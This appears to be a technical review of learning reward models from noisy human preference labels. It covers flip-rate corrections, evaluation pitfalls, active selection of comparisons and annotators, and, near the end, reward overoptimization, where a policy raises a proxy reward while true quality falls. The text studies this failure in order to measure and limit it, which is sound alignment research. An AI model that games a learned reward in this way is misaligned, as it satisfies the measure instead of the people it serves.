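| 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.014 |
| 0.20 (correct) | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.084 |
| 0.30 | 1.10 (impossible) | unlimited |

Overestimating the flip rate by five percentage points is about six times as harmful as underestimating it by five, and slightly worse than making no correction. A cautious developer would therefore choose a value toward the low end of the plausible range. The asymmetry is strongest on lopsided pairs. On a more even pair, with p = 0.6, assuming a flip rate of 0.25 raises the reported probability only to 0.62.

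An assumed noise rate of 0.3 implies that labels can favor one response in a pair at most 70% of the time, which contradicts the 74% in the data. Forward correction then pushes the predicted probability toward 1, where its loss levels off. The backward loss has no lower limit in this case and keeps falling as the margin grows. A network shares its parameters across many pairs, so it may not fully minimize either loss, but both push its predictions on lopsided pairs toward certainty.

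An error in the estimated flip rate doesn't change the ranking as long as the estimate is below 0.5 and the corrected probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so accuracy tests won't reveal the error.

### The evaluation trap

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from the same dataset. A model that correctly predicts 0.9 looks overconfident on these comparisons because, by the flip equation, only 74% of the labels favor the first response. The next table compares the losses on both kinds of test labels for the same example.

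| Loss | Reported probability | Gap, recorded labels | Log-loss, recorded labels | Gap, clean labels | Log-loss, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.74 | 0 | 0.573 | 0.16 | 0.406 |
| Smoothing | 0.644 | 0.096 | 0.594 | 0.256 | 0.499 |
| Either correction | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.677 | 0 | 0.325 |

The corrected model ranks last on recorded labels, behind even label smoothing, but first on clean labels. This reversal can happen even with proper scoring rules, because they reward predicting the true probability of whatever labels the test uses.

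If every test label has the same 20% chance of being flipped, a model that predicts 75% of clean labels correctly will match 65% of the recorded ones. All accuracy scores move toward 50%, but the better model still scores higher. This is one reason accuracy on a noisy benchmark can be informative even when calibration measured on the same benchmark is misleading.

The trap also affects the choice of flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest setting rDPO's rate by cross-validation, which compares several values on held-out data. If they are compared by ordinary log-loss on the recorded labels, a developer with enough data will choose a rate of zero, because the uncorrected model predicts those labels best.

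A fairer check passes the corrected probability back through the flip equation before comparing it with recorded labels. A reported 0.9 with ε = 0.2 predicts a recorded frequency of 0.74, which matches the labels, but a reported 0.98 with ε = 0.25 also predicts 0.74. The check can therefore find errors in how the model fits the labels, but it can't determine the flip rate from a single pair. Across pairs with different margins, the flip rate is confounded with the reward scale, just as it is in estimation.

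A sound test therefore needs some labels with few or no recording errors. Developers could draw a random sample of pairs and ask careful annotators from the same population to judge them, with enough time and a chance to correct misclicks. Choosing suspicious-looking pairs instead would overrepresent flips and close calls. With 100 clean labels on pairs where the model reports 0.9, the standard error is three percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 0.9 from 0.74. Distinguishing 0.9 from the 0.84 that results from a slightly low flip rate would take about 400 clean labels.

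The annotators shouldn't try to reach a consensus on each pair. Consensus turns a 90 to 10 split into a unanimous verdict, so a model that correctly assigns a probability of 0.9 would look underconfident. Majority votes have the same effect. If 74% of individual labels favor the first response, the majority of eleven independent labels favors it 96% of the time.

Developers can instead use the share of votes from many annotators per pair. But that share approaches 0.74, not 0.9, so they still need an independent estimate of the flip rate, for example from repeated questions.

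### Simulations with clean test labels

Simulations avoid this problem because researchers know which labels they flipped. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, from October 2026, tests several losses on simulated comparisons in which the margin is a weighted sum of 10 or 50 features. Its method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1, which amounts to forward correction with a flip rate of 1−w for that label. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction contradicts the label strongly enough.

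The paper also tests the noise-aware estimator that John Copas described in 1988, which is forward correction with one flip rate for all labels. The table shows each method's relative error when flips are random. Relative error is the distance between the estimated and true feature weights, divided by the length of the true weight vector, so it includes errors in both the scale and direction of the reward.

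| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.162 | 0.364 | 0.563 | 0.728 | 0.872 |
| Smoothing (cDPO) | 0.239 | 0.443 | 0.612 | 0.756 | 0.884 |
| Backward correction (rDPO) | 0.445 | 0.219 | 0.303 | 0.436 | 0.667 |
| Forward correction (Copas) | 0.311 | 0.212 | 0.289 | 0.404 | 0.634 |
| RW-DPO | 0.178 | 0.227 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.612 |

The results agree with the calculations for unlimited data. Both corrections clearly reduce the error when there are flips, and smoothing increases it at every flip rate. There were 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons for at most 50 weights, so the model had little capacity to memorize labels, and there was little overconfidence for smoothing to offset. The first column shows the error added by correcting for flips that don't exist, which was largest for rDPO.

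Almost all of the improvement was in the scale of the estimated weights. The average angle between the estimated and true weights was similar for every method, at 0.374 to 0.391 radians, compared with 0.383 for the plain loss. Random flips made the model underconfident without systematically changing which responses it preferred, so correcting for them mainly improves calibration and has little effect on ranking.

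Under random flips, the average log-loss on 5,000 clean test comparisons per run was 0.545 for RW-DPO and 0.546 for the Copas estimator. Estimating a weight for every label therefore barely improved the predicted probabilities compared with using a single flip rate. This is unsurprising because a single rate is the correct model for random flips.

A single flip rate is the wrong model when flips depend on the content of the pair. A second set of simulations concentrated flips on pairs with a high value of a feature unrelated to the true preference. When feature values were skewed, these flips also changed the direction of the learned reward.

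| Method | Relative error | Angle error (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| Backward correction (rDPO) | 0.556 | 0.592 |
| Forward correction (Copas) | 0.530 | 0.571 |
| RW-DPO | 0.526 | 0.566 |

Backward correction reduced the relative error but did not change the angle, so it made the model more confident in a direction that was still wrong. RW-DPO did slightly better, with the lowest log-loss on clean labels (0.579), but it removed only a small part of the directional error. With 40% of labels flipped, no method recovered the correct direction.

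The paper chose every method's settings, including the assumed flip rates, by log-loss on clean validation labels, which developers often lack. These labels made up 20% of each dataset, either 400 or 1,600 comparisons, which is enough to estimate a flip rate fairly well or to adjust the probabilities directly. The simulations therefore show what the corrections can do with a well-chosen flip rate, but not how well the corrections work with one estimated from noisy labels alone.

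### Win rates and accuracy on language models

The same paper reports results for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback. An AI judge compared its answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality. The table shows the results with 30% of the labels flipped. Smoothing and backward correction used the true flip rate.

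| Method | Win rate | Accuracy on clean test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss (DPO) | 34.5% | 65.3% |
| Smoothing (cDPO) | 29.9% | 66.9% |
| Backward correction (rDPO) | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| RW-DPO | 55.1% | 61.2% |

The method with the best accuracy had the worst win rate, and vice versa, so neither metric can substitute for the other here. Neither one measures calibration.

The paper reports log-loss for the language model only from a few tuning runs with 20% of the labels flipped. The chosen setting of RW-DPO had a validation log-loss of 0.615 and a win rate of 72.7% against DPO trained for half as long. A setting that down-weighted labels more readily wrote answers that were nearly as good, with a win rate of 69.7%, but its log-loss of 0.773 was worse than the 0.693 from giving every pair a probability of 0.5.

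RW-DPO also identified flipped labels less reliably for the language model than in the simulations. When only lopsided simulated pairs had flips, 91% of the labels it flagged had actually been flipped, compared with 24% to 50% for the language model, depending on the flip rate.

Other tests of corrected losses on language models also rely on measures of output quality. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, Chowdhury and colleagues assumed a flip rate of 0.1 and added no flips. For Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. Liang and colleagues report win rates for ROPO, and Cao and colleagues report them for RE-PO. Hölder-DPO's improvements after filtering also come from an AI judge. Raj's PEBS study measured log-loss on comparisons, but it corrected for people's rating habits, not for flipped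 labels.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts confidence after training and doesn't need a model of the noise. Guo and colleagues introduced it to reduce overconfidence in neural networks. It divides every margin by one number, the temperature, chosen to minimize log-loss on held-out labels. Dividing by the temperature doesn't change the ranking of responses.

If the held-out labels contain flips, temperature scaling has the same problem as evaluation on those labels, because it fits the model's confidence to the recorded labels rather than the correct ones. In the example, a temperature of 2.1 would turn a correct 0.9 back into 0.74. A developer who corrects the loss and then fits a temperature on recorded labels may undo much of the correction.

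Temperature scaling on clean held-out labels can adjust an uncorrected model in the right direction, but a single temperature cannot reverse the flip equation for every pair. The table shows a temperature that gives the correct probability at p = 0.9 when the flip rate is 0.2.

| Clean probability | Uncorrected model | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
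| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

The error is small for close pairs, where label flips have almost the same effect as rescaling the margins. It is larger for lopsided pairs, because flips cap the recorded probabilities and stretching the margins does not properly remove that cap. A developer with clean labels could fit the flip rate and the temperature together to account for both flips and overconfidence.

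Li and colleagues compared temperature scaling with two ways of training AI judges, or autoraters, to match a distribution of preferences. The first trained a judge on each response's share of the votes, using 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. The second used reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one vote each and rewarded the judge according to the Brier score. The votes came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. To test the judges, the researchers compared each one's probability for a response with that response's share of ten further votes.

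| Method | Squared error, Gemma-2-9B | Squared error, Qwen-2.5-7B | ECE, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge's raw scores | 0.116 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Training on vote shares | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

Temperature scaling achieved about 80% of the best method's reduction in squared error for Gemma and about 70% for Qwen, although it adjusts only one number. It could not correct the judges' position bias. After temperature scaling, Qwen chose the same response in both orders for 65% of pairs, compared with 90% after reinforcement learning.

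The comparison between the two training methods can also help in planning annotation. With the same total number of votes, one vote on each of many prompts worked better than ten votes on each of a few. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the judge can learn probabilities from single votes on many similar pairs. However, the methods also differ in ways other than how votes are distributed, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of having more prompts.

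Li and colleagues measured calibration directly, but against the votes of an AI model, Gemini, rather than clean human preferences. They did not flip any labels, and any recording errors by Gemini would count as part of the target. Training on single votes with a 20% flip rate would train a judge to output 0.74 where the clean probability is 0.9, because the Brier score has the same minimum as the plain loss. Their test on human judgments used the majority vote of three annotators as the correct answer and reported agreement, precision, recall and the F1 score. The trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority on 73% of the samples, but the test did not measure whether its probabilities matched how often people preferred an answer.

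## Choosing which comparisons to label next

Labels are expensive, so developers may choose which comparisons to send to annotators instead of drawing them at random. In active learning, a model trained on the existing labels scores a pool of unlabeled pairs, annotators label the highest-scoring ones, and the model trains again. Most scoring methods give higher scores to pairs the model is unsure about. A model can be unsure because it hasn't learned the reward well (epistemic uncertainty) or because labels on that pair are unpredictable (aleatoric uncertainty, which includes recording errors). More labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

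### Three ways to score a pair

Predictive entropy measures how unpredictable a label is. If the label favors the first response with probability q, its entropy in bits is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q).

Entropy is 1 bit at q = 0.5 and 0.47 bits at q = 0.9, so this score selects the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5. Some methods for language models use "entropy" differently. *CoAct* (2026) describes one method that selects prompts where the language model's answers are least predictable, and another that selects pairs with uncertain Bradley-Terry probabilities.

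Ensemble disagreement requires several reward models, trained from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Each comparison's score is the variance of the models' predicted probabilities.

Expected information gain measures how much one label should reduce uncertainty about which model is right. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) calculates it as the entropy of the models' average probability minus the average of their individual entropies. The table compares the three scores for an ensemble of two equally likely models.

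| The models' probabilities | Entropy of the average | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.160 | 0.531 |
| 0.99 and 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.021 | 0.141 |

Entropy gives the top two pairs the same score. But when both models predict 0.5, the label can't favor either model. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) compare this situation to a group of doctors who all say they can't make a diagnosis, and disagreement between models to a group who make contradictory diagnoses.

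A score based on entropy also favors pairs with more recording errors. Suppose both models correctly estimate that 95% of clean preferences favor the first response, but annotators flip 40% of the labels. The recorded probability is then 0.59, with an entropy of 0.98 bits, compared with 0.72 bits for a pair with a probability of 0.8 and no flips. Developers using this score would therefore spend their budget on the pair with the noisier labels.

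A single model's probability can't show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic and how much is aleatoric. Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato (2026) prove this for normally distributed predictions in *Decoupled PFNs*. Without additional assumptions or data, any split of the total variance between the two is consistent with the same prediction.

### Information gain when labels flip

An annotator returns a recorded label, so the calculation has to use recorded probabilities. If model m gives a clean probability pₘ, the flip equation converts it to qₘ = ε + (1−2ε)pₘ, and the expected information gain is

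H(average of qₘ) − average of H(qₘ).

When the models predict 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Without flips, each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the gain is 0.531 bits. With a flip rate of 0.2, the probabilities for the recorded label become 0.74 and 0.26, each with an entropy of 0.827 bits, and the gain falls to 0.173 bits. When the models disagree only slightly about a fairly close pair, flips multiply the gain by about (1−2ε)², which also determines how much extra data noisy labels require.

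An ensemble trained without a noise correction predicts recorded labels, so if its members are accurate, developers can calculate the gain without a separate flip rate. A noise-corrected ensemble predicts clean preferences, so developers have to apply the flip rate to its predictions before calculating the gain.

Different flip rates can reverse the order of two pairs:

| The models' probabilities | Flip rate | Gain if labels were clean | Gain with flips |
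|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.531 | 0.075 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.278 | 0.222 |

A developer who ignores flips would label the pair in the top row, although the other pair offers about three times as much information.

If both pairs had the same flip rate, the top pair would stay ahead at any rate below 0.5. A uniform rate can reorder less symmetric pairs, because flips reduce the gain most where the models are nearly certain. For instance, a pair for which the models predict 0.99 and 0.80 has a gain of 0.083 bits on clean labels, compared with 0.066 for a pair with predictions of 0.65 and 0.35. At a flip rate of 0.2, the gains are 0.012 and 0.024. Such reversals involve pairs with small gains, so a uniform rate usually has little effect on selection, and knowing which pairs are noisier matters far more than knowing the average flip rate.

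### Does selection beat random sampling?

Christiano and colleagues chose clips by ensemble disagreement, which improved learning in about three quarters of their robot and Atari tasks. In an early test on language models, Gleave and Irving (2022, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*) trained a 417-million-parameter model on human comparisons of summaries. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for one of them, up to a total of 4,096 labels. Choosing the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 0.5 did not significantly outperform choosing at random, and neither did two ensemble-based methods.

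Gleave and Irving suspect that the entropy method favored pairs on which human labels are highly random. Ensembles should avoid this problem, so Gleave and Irving tested how well disagreement among ensemble members identifies a model's mistakes. They drew labels from a model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the correct probabilities. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, probably because every member started from the same pretrained language model and so made similar mistakes. More recently, *RewardUQ* compared several uncertainty methods for reward models and found that model size and initialization had the largest effect on performance.

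Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty more accurately may help, but a method's success depends on the task. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen methods on image datasets in which many people had labeled each item. The researchers treated the label frequencies as the correct probabilities, which let them measure regret, the part of a model's error that comes from imperfect knowledge. The methods that best identified regret were often not the best at choosing which items to label next, and some methods ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another.

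Two new methods separate the uncertainties more directly. JUCAL adjusts an ensemble with two numbers, one controlling the members' confidence and the other controlling the spread between members. On text classification, it reduced log-loss by up to 15% compared with other calibration methods. Bergna and colleagues trained models on simulated tasks in which they knew both the true signal and the noise. Selecting by epistemic uncertainty alone usually worked better than selecting by total uncertainty, most clearly in finding good training settings for other models. Neither experiment involved preference labels.

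Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that active selection had almost no benefit for language models trained on preferences. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, generating new answers throughout training and having AI judges label them. The selection method picked the prompts with the least predictable answers, then the pairs with the largest predicted margins. Its win rates were no better than random sampling's, and each round took about 20 times as long. Active selection did prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness labels from one judge, random sampling reduced its average benchmark score by 9.6 points, with large differences between runs, while active selection left the score unchanged.

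Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method and did not model label noise, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from noise-aware information gain. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that selecting pairs by information gain helped when the annotation budget was tight, but a different pairing method produced the best rankings when the budget was almost unlimited.

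### Close pairs or lopsided pairs

Researchers also disagree about whether to label close pairs or lopsided ones. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that pairs with small predicted margins produced better language models. Its labels came from a simulated annotator, and it assumed every label took equal effort, although close pairs can take people longer to judge.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to label close pairs when the goal is to identify the better response in every pair. A pair whose plausible margins run from 1 to 4 already has a clear winner, despite the wide range. Zhao and Jun would instead label a pair whose margins run from −0.1 to 0.3, because that range includes zero and the winner is still unknown. They report better accuracy than existing methods on real and simulated preferences.

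Zhao and Jun's analysis assumes that labels follow the link function without additional flips. With p = 0.52, the majority's lead equals two standard errors after 2,500 independent labels, or about 6,900 if the flip rate is 0.2. A reward model can reduce the number of labels needed by learning from similar pairs. But choosing the wrong winner in such a close pair does little harm, and a calibrated model also has to distinguish a margin of 1 from a margin of 4, which Zhao and Jun's goal doesn't require once the winner is known.

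Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had more success in *ActiveUltraFeedback* with pairs of answers that differ widely in quality. They generated answers with 30 language models and used an ensemble to estimate each answer's reward and uncertainty. One of their methods, DeltaUCB, selects the two answers with the largest plausible difference in quality, and an AI judge then labels the pair. DeltaUCB and a related method outperformed standard selection methods for training both reward models and, directly, language models. They matched or exceeded the results of fixed datasets with as little as one sixth of the labels.

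Differences between the pools of answers may explain part of the conflict. Thirty models of different sizes can produce answers that vary widely in quality, while answers from a single model are often similar. Lopsided pairs are also the ones that reveal the flip rate, because they produce fewer sincere votes for the worse response. However, Melikidze and colleagues compared methods by benchmark score, so their results don't show which pairs are best for calibration.

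### Relabeling a pair or labeling a new one

Developers can also spend their budget on second opinions. If three annotators try to report the same clean preference and each makes an independent error 20% of the time, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

Three votes therefore cut the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, but they cost three times as much as one. For close pairs, the information in a label is proportional to (1−2ε)², which is 0.36 for one vote and 0.63 for the majority of three. One vote on each of three equally useful new pairs provides 1.08 in total, about 1.7 times as much as the majority vote on a single pair. Li and colleagues likewise found that one vote on each of many prompts worked better than ten votes on each of a few.

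Relabeling is more efficient when it targets labels that contradict the reward. At a margin of 4 and a flip rate of 0.1, about 11% of labels do so, and these include 98% of the flips. At a margin of 1 with the same flip rate, developers would have to recheck 32% of the labels to find 73% of the flips.

Targeted relabeling can distort the data, though. Suppose developers replace every label that favors the worse response at a margin of 1 with a new label from another annotator. Only 10% of the final labels would then favor the worse response, compared with 27% of clean preferences. Keeping both labels and modeling them together avoids this bias. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) similarly argues that active learning should separate meaningful disagreement from annotation error when choosing both items and annotators.

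Several methods for classification account for noisy labels during selection. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) assumes that the annotator has a fixed error rate and that the initial dataset contains errors at the same rate. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) labels similar images instead of relabeling the same image. Its method flags labels that look wrong, estimates the noise rate from the share it flagged, and returns to the parts of the dataset where those labels were. If errors cluster in certain regions, it lowers the priority of those regions as the estimated noise rate rises. This improved several selection methods on image datasets.

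### Choosing which annotator to ask

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that asking a less reliable annotator can be more informative than asking the most reliable one. They used the trust model, in which annotators make more errors on close comparisons. An annotator with very high trust picks the better response every time, so the labels show which response is better but not by how much. A less reliable annotator's errors show the size of the gap, because they are more frequent when the gap is small.

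A label from an annotator with trust t provides t²σ(tΔ)(1−σ(tΔ)) of information about the margin Δ. Doubling the information per label halves the number of labels needed for the same precision. The table shows the result for a pair with a margin of 2.

| Trust | Better response chosen | Information per label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.049 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 1.2 | 92% | 0.110 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.071 |
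| 4 | 99.97% | 0.005 |

For any margin between two responses, the most informative annotator is one who chooses the better response about 92% of the time. Barnett and colleagues tested this idea with 21 simulated annotators who compared restaurants described by three features. Choosing the annotator with the greatest expected benefit for each question worked better than always asking the most reliable one or asking one at random. The method started with highly reliable annotators to learn which of two restaurants was better, then shifted to less reliable ones to learn by how much.

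The advantage of using less reliable annotators disappears if their errors are random flips. A careless annotator's labels are then equivalent to a more careful annotator's labels with extra flips added, so they can never contain more information. On close pairs, annotators who flip labels at random look nearly identical to those whose errors depend on the gap between responses, so developers need evidence from lopsided pairs before they deliberately choose less reliable people.

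Cost is a stronger reason to ask less accurate annotators. On close pairs, a label from an expert with a flip rate of 0.05 contains 0.81 / 0.36 = 2.25 times as much information as one from an annotator with a flip rate of 0.2. If the expert charges more than 2.25 times as much, the other annotator provides more information per dollar. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that accounts for these costs and also decides when to stop asking questions and act on what it has learned. In simulations of recommending academic conferences, it outperformed methods with a fixed learning period, and choosing a specific annotator worked better than choosing one at random. The paper's problems are small enough to track every plausible reward function, which is impossible for a language model.

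Both studies assume that all annotators share the same reward. If their rewards differ, a method that selects annotators for reliability can exclude people with minority views.

### Using an estimated noise model for language-model preferences

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) estimates annotator noise from real language-model preferences and uses the estimates to choose comparisons. The study divided the annotators in PRISM into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. It estimated a trust value for each group on each topic, together with a reward based on fixed features from Gemma-7b. With the trust values fixed, the algorithm repeatedly chose the pair and annotator group that would most reduce the range of plausible reward functions.

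Liu and colleagues trained each reward model on 5,000 comparisons and had it pick the best of two to four answers to each prompt. The table shows the average human rating (0 to 100) of the chosen answers for two batch sizes.

| What the algorithm chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotator groups | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Annotator groups only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Pairs only | 68.45 | 68.43 |
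| Neither (random) | 68.71 | 69.27 |

On real preferences, choosing both pairs and annotators gave the best results, but it beat random selection by only 0.5 to 1.0 points. Choosing pairs alone did worse than random selection, but in the study's simulations it helped more than choosing annotators. Real preferences fit the assumed model less closely, which may explain the difference.

Because the scale of the rewards is arbitrary, one trust value has to be fixed. Liu and colleagues set the value to 1 for all 14 groups on one topic, so the other trust values depend on the assumption that the groups are equally reliable on that topic. In a simulation, selection remained stable when they added random errors to the trust values, but all of these errors were positive.

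The study models insensitive annotators rather than random flips, and its trust values do not vary between pairs on the same topic. No published experiment appears to use an estimated flip rate for each pair to choose which language-model comparisons to label, although differences in flip rate between pairs have the largest effect on information gain. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) comes closer, but for classification. It estimates label noise from the labeler's accuracy and the model's uncertainty about the item, then maximizes information gain while limiting the expected noise.

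### How selection affects the noise estimate

Selecting close pairs makes the flip rate harder to estimate. If the flip rate is 0.1 and the margins are known, estimating it with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,100 labels at a margin of 4, but about 40,000 at a margin of 0.5. Selecting close pairs can therefore improve the ranking of responses while providing almost no evidence about the flip rate.

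Selection also changes the mix of pairs. Suppose 80% of the pool consists of easy pairs with a flip rate of 5%, and the rest are hard pairs with a flip rate of 35%. The overall flip rate is 11%, but if the algorithm selects equal numbers of easy and hard pairs, the rate among the collected labels is 20%. Applying that figure to the whole pool would make the corrected reward model overconfident on easy pairs.

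If selection depends only on the pairs and earlier labels, fitting the flip equation to the selected data is still valid as long as the noise model is correct. The problem arises when developers fit a single rate to pairs with different rates. They can recover the pool's average by weighting each label by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection. In the example, easy pairs would get a weight of 1.6 and hard pairs 0.4, which restores the 11%. Weighting can't correct for an algorithm that always takes the highest-scoring pairs, because the other pairs have no chance of selection.

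A wrong noise estimate can also prevent its own correction. If developers estimate a flip rate of 0.45 for some topic, the pair with model probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an expected gain of only 0.005 bits. The algorithm will then avoid the topic, even if the true flip rate is 0.1. The same can happen with annotators. About 8% of those with a reliability of 0.9 will get at least two of their first five labels wrong, and if the algorithm stops asking them, it will get no new labels to correct its estimate. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) warns that early training on partly wrong labels makes later estimates of both annotator performance and the value of new labels unreliable. One method it covers therefore explores the annotators' performance before favoring the best ones.

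Choosing comparisons by information gain can favor those that teach developers about label noise instead of preferences. Suppose two models both give a clean probability of 0.9, but one has a flip rate of 0 and the other a flip rate of 0.4. After accounting for flips, their probabilities for the recorded label are 0.90 and 0.58, so collecting that label has an expected gain of 0.10 bits, all of it about the flip rate. This information may be worth the labeling cost if the noise estimate is poor, but developers should calculate the two kinds of gain separately.

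Developers can limit these problems by setting aside part of the budget for randomly chosen pairs, including some that the same annotator judges twice. The random pairs show how common errors are across the whole pool, and the repeated ones help separate unstable answers from differences of opinion. Developers can also add lopsided pairs to measure the flip rate, as long as they don't assume the same rate applies to close pairs.

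## Optimizing a policy against a noise-corrected reward model

Developers use a reward model mainly to improve a language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning. Raising the learned reward improves the policy's answers at first, but past some point the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls, a failure known as overoptimization. Correcting the reward for label noise can change which answers score highest. It can also change how strongly training pushes the policy toward those answers, which can do harm.

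### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward

Having people score answers at every stage of training would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labeled by the gold model. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

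They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, usually with a penalty on its distance from the starting model. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical models and grows as the policy favors answers that the starting model rarely gives. For best-of-n sampling it is

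KL = log n − (n−1)/n,

or 1.4 for ten samples and 5.9 for a thousand.

With d = √KL, the gain in gold reward over the starting policy closely followed two formulas:

- **Best-of-n:** d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly overoptimization erodes it. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. Drawing more samples than that makes the chosen answers worse. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training comparisons also reduced overoptimization.

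Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain, so distances are comparable only within one method. Changing the penalty moved the policy to another point on the same curve, much like stopping training earlier or later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward.

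The gold model always marked the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. These proxies therefore overoptimized without a single wrong label.

### When flips change the ranking

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the rewards, so doubling every reward, or applying any other strictly increasing function, does not change which answer it selects. A correction that only stretched the rewards would therefore improve calibration but have no effect on best-of-n.

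Uniform flips are not a stretch of this kind, because they act on each compared pair and not on the reward itself. Ordinary training turns a true margin of Δ into a fitted margin of

log(q / (1−q)), with q = ε + (1−2ε)σ(Δ).

At a flip rate of 0.1, the probability q that a label favors the better response cannot exceed 0.9, so the fitted margin between two compared responses cannot exceed 2.20, however much better one of them is. But margins add along a chain of comparisons, so two moderate margins can sum to more than a large one that has hit this cap.

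In the following example, annotators compare A with C directly, and B reaches C only through D.

| Comparison | True margin | Recorded frequency | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 4 | 0.886 | 2.05 |
| B over D | 1.8 | 0.787 | 1.30 |
| D over C | 1.8 | 0.787 | 1.30 |

Answer A's true reward is 4 above C's and B's is 3.6 above C's, so A is the best answer. Without correction, the fitted reward model scores A 2.05 above C and B 2.61 above C, so best-of-n sampling picks B. More labels on the same three pairs would not help. Forward correction with the right flip rate restores the margins to 4 and 3.6, which ranks A first.

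A partial correction may not be enough. With an assumed flip rate of 0.05, the margins over C become 2.56 for A and 3.01 for B, so A and B are still in the wrong order. The order becomes right only when the assumed rate reaches about 0.09. A test of pairwise accuracy on the kinds of pairs in the dataset would not detect the problem, because the ranking within each compared pair was already correct.

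The reversal also depends on which pairs the annotators see. If they compare all six pairs of the four responses equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses by their share of wins. Label flips change a response's noise-free share w to ε + (1−2ε)w, which keeps the order. A's share falls from 83% to 76% and B's from 74% to 70%, so A stays ahead, but the fitted margins are still too small.

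Real preference data look more like the chain than the balanced design, since each response typically appears in one comparison. But a neural network averages over many overlapping chains of similar texts, which may make reversals rare. In the linear simulations of RW-DPO, random flips hardly changed the direction of the learned reward.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) theoretically analyzes DPO and related losses over a limited number of training steps, on a simplified task with two kinds of prompts that call for opposite answers. If the two kinds are well separated and examples are plentiful, the model orders almost all new pairs correctly even at flip rates close to one half. Poorly separated data need many more examples. Neither result shows how often reversals occur among the top-scoring answers to a prompt, which are the ones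 that matter for best-of-n.

### Wider margins weaken the penalty

Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. With a penalty weight λ, training maximizes the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, restate the known solution: the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

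π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ),

where π₀(y) is the answer's probability under the starting model and r(y) is its reward. Only the ratio r/λ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

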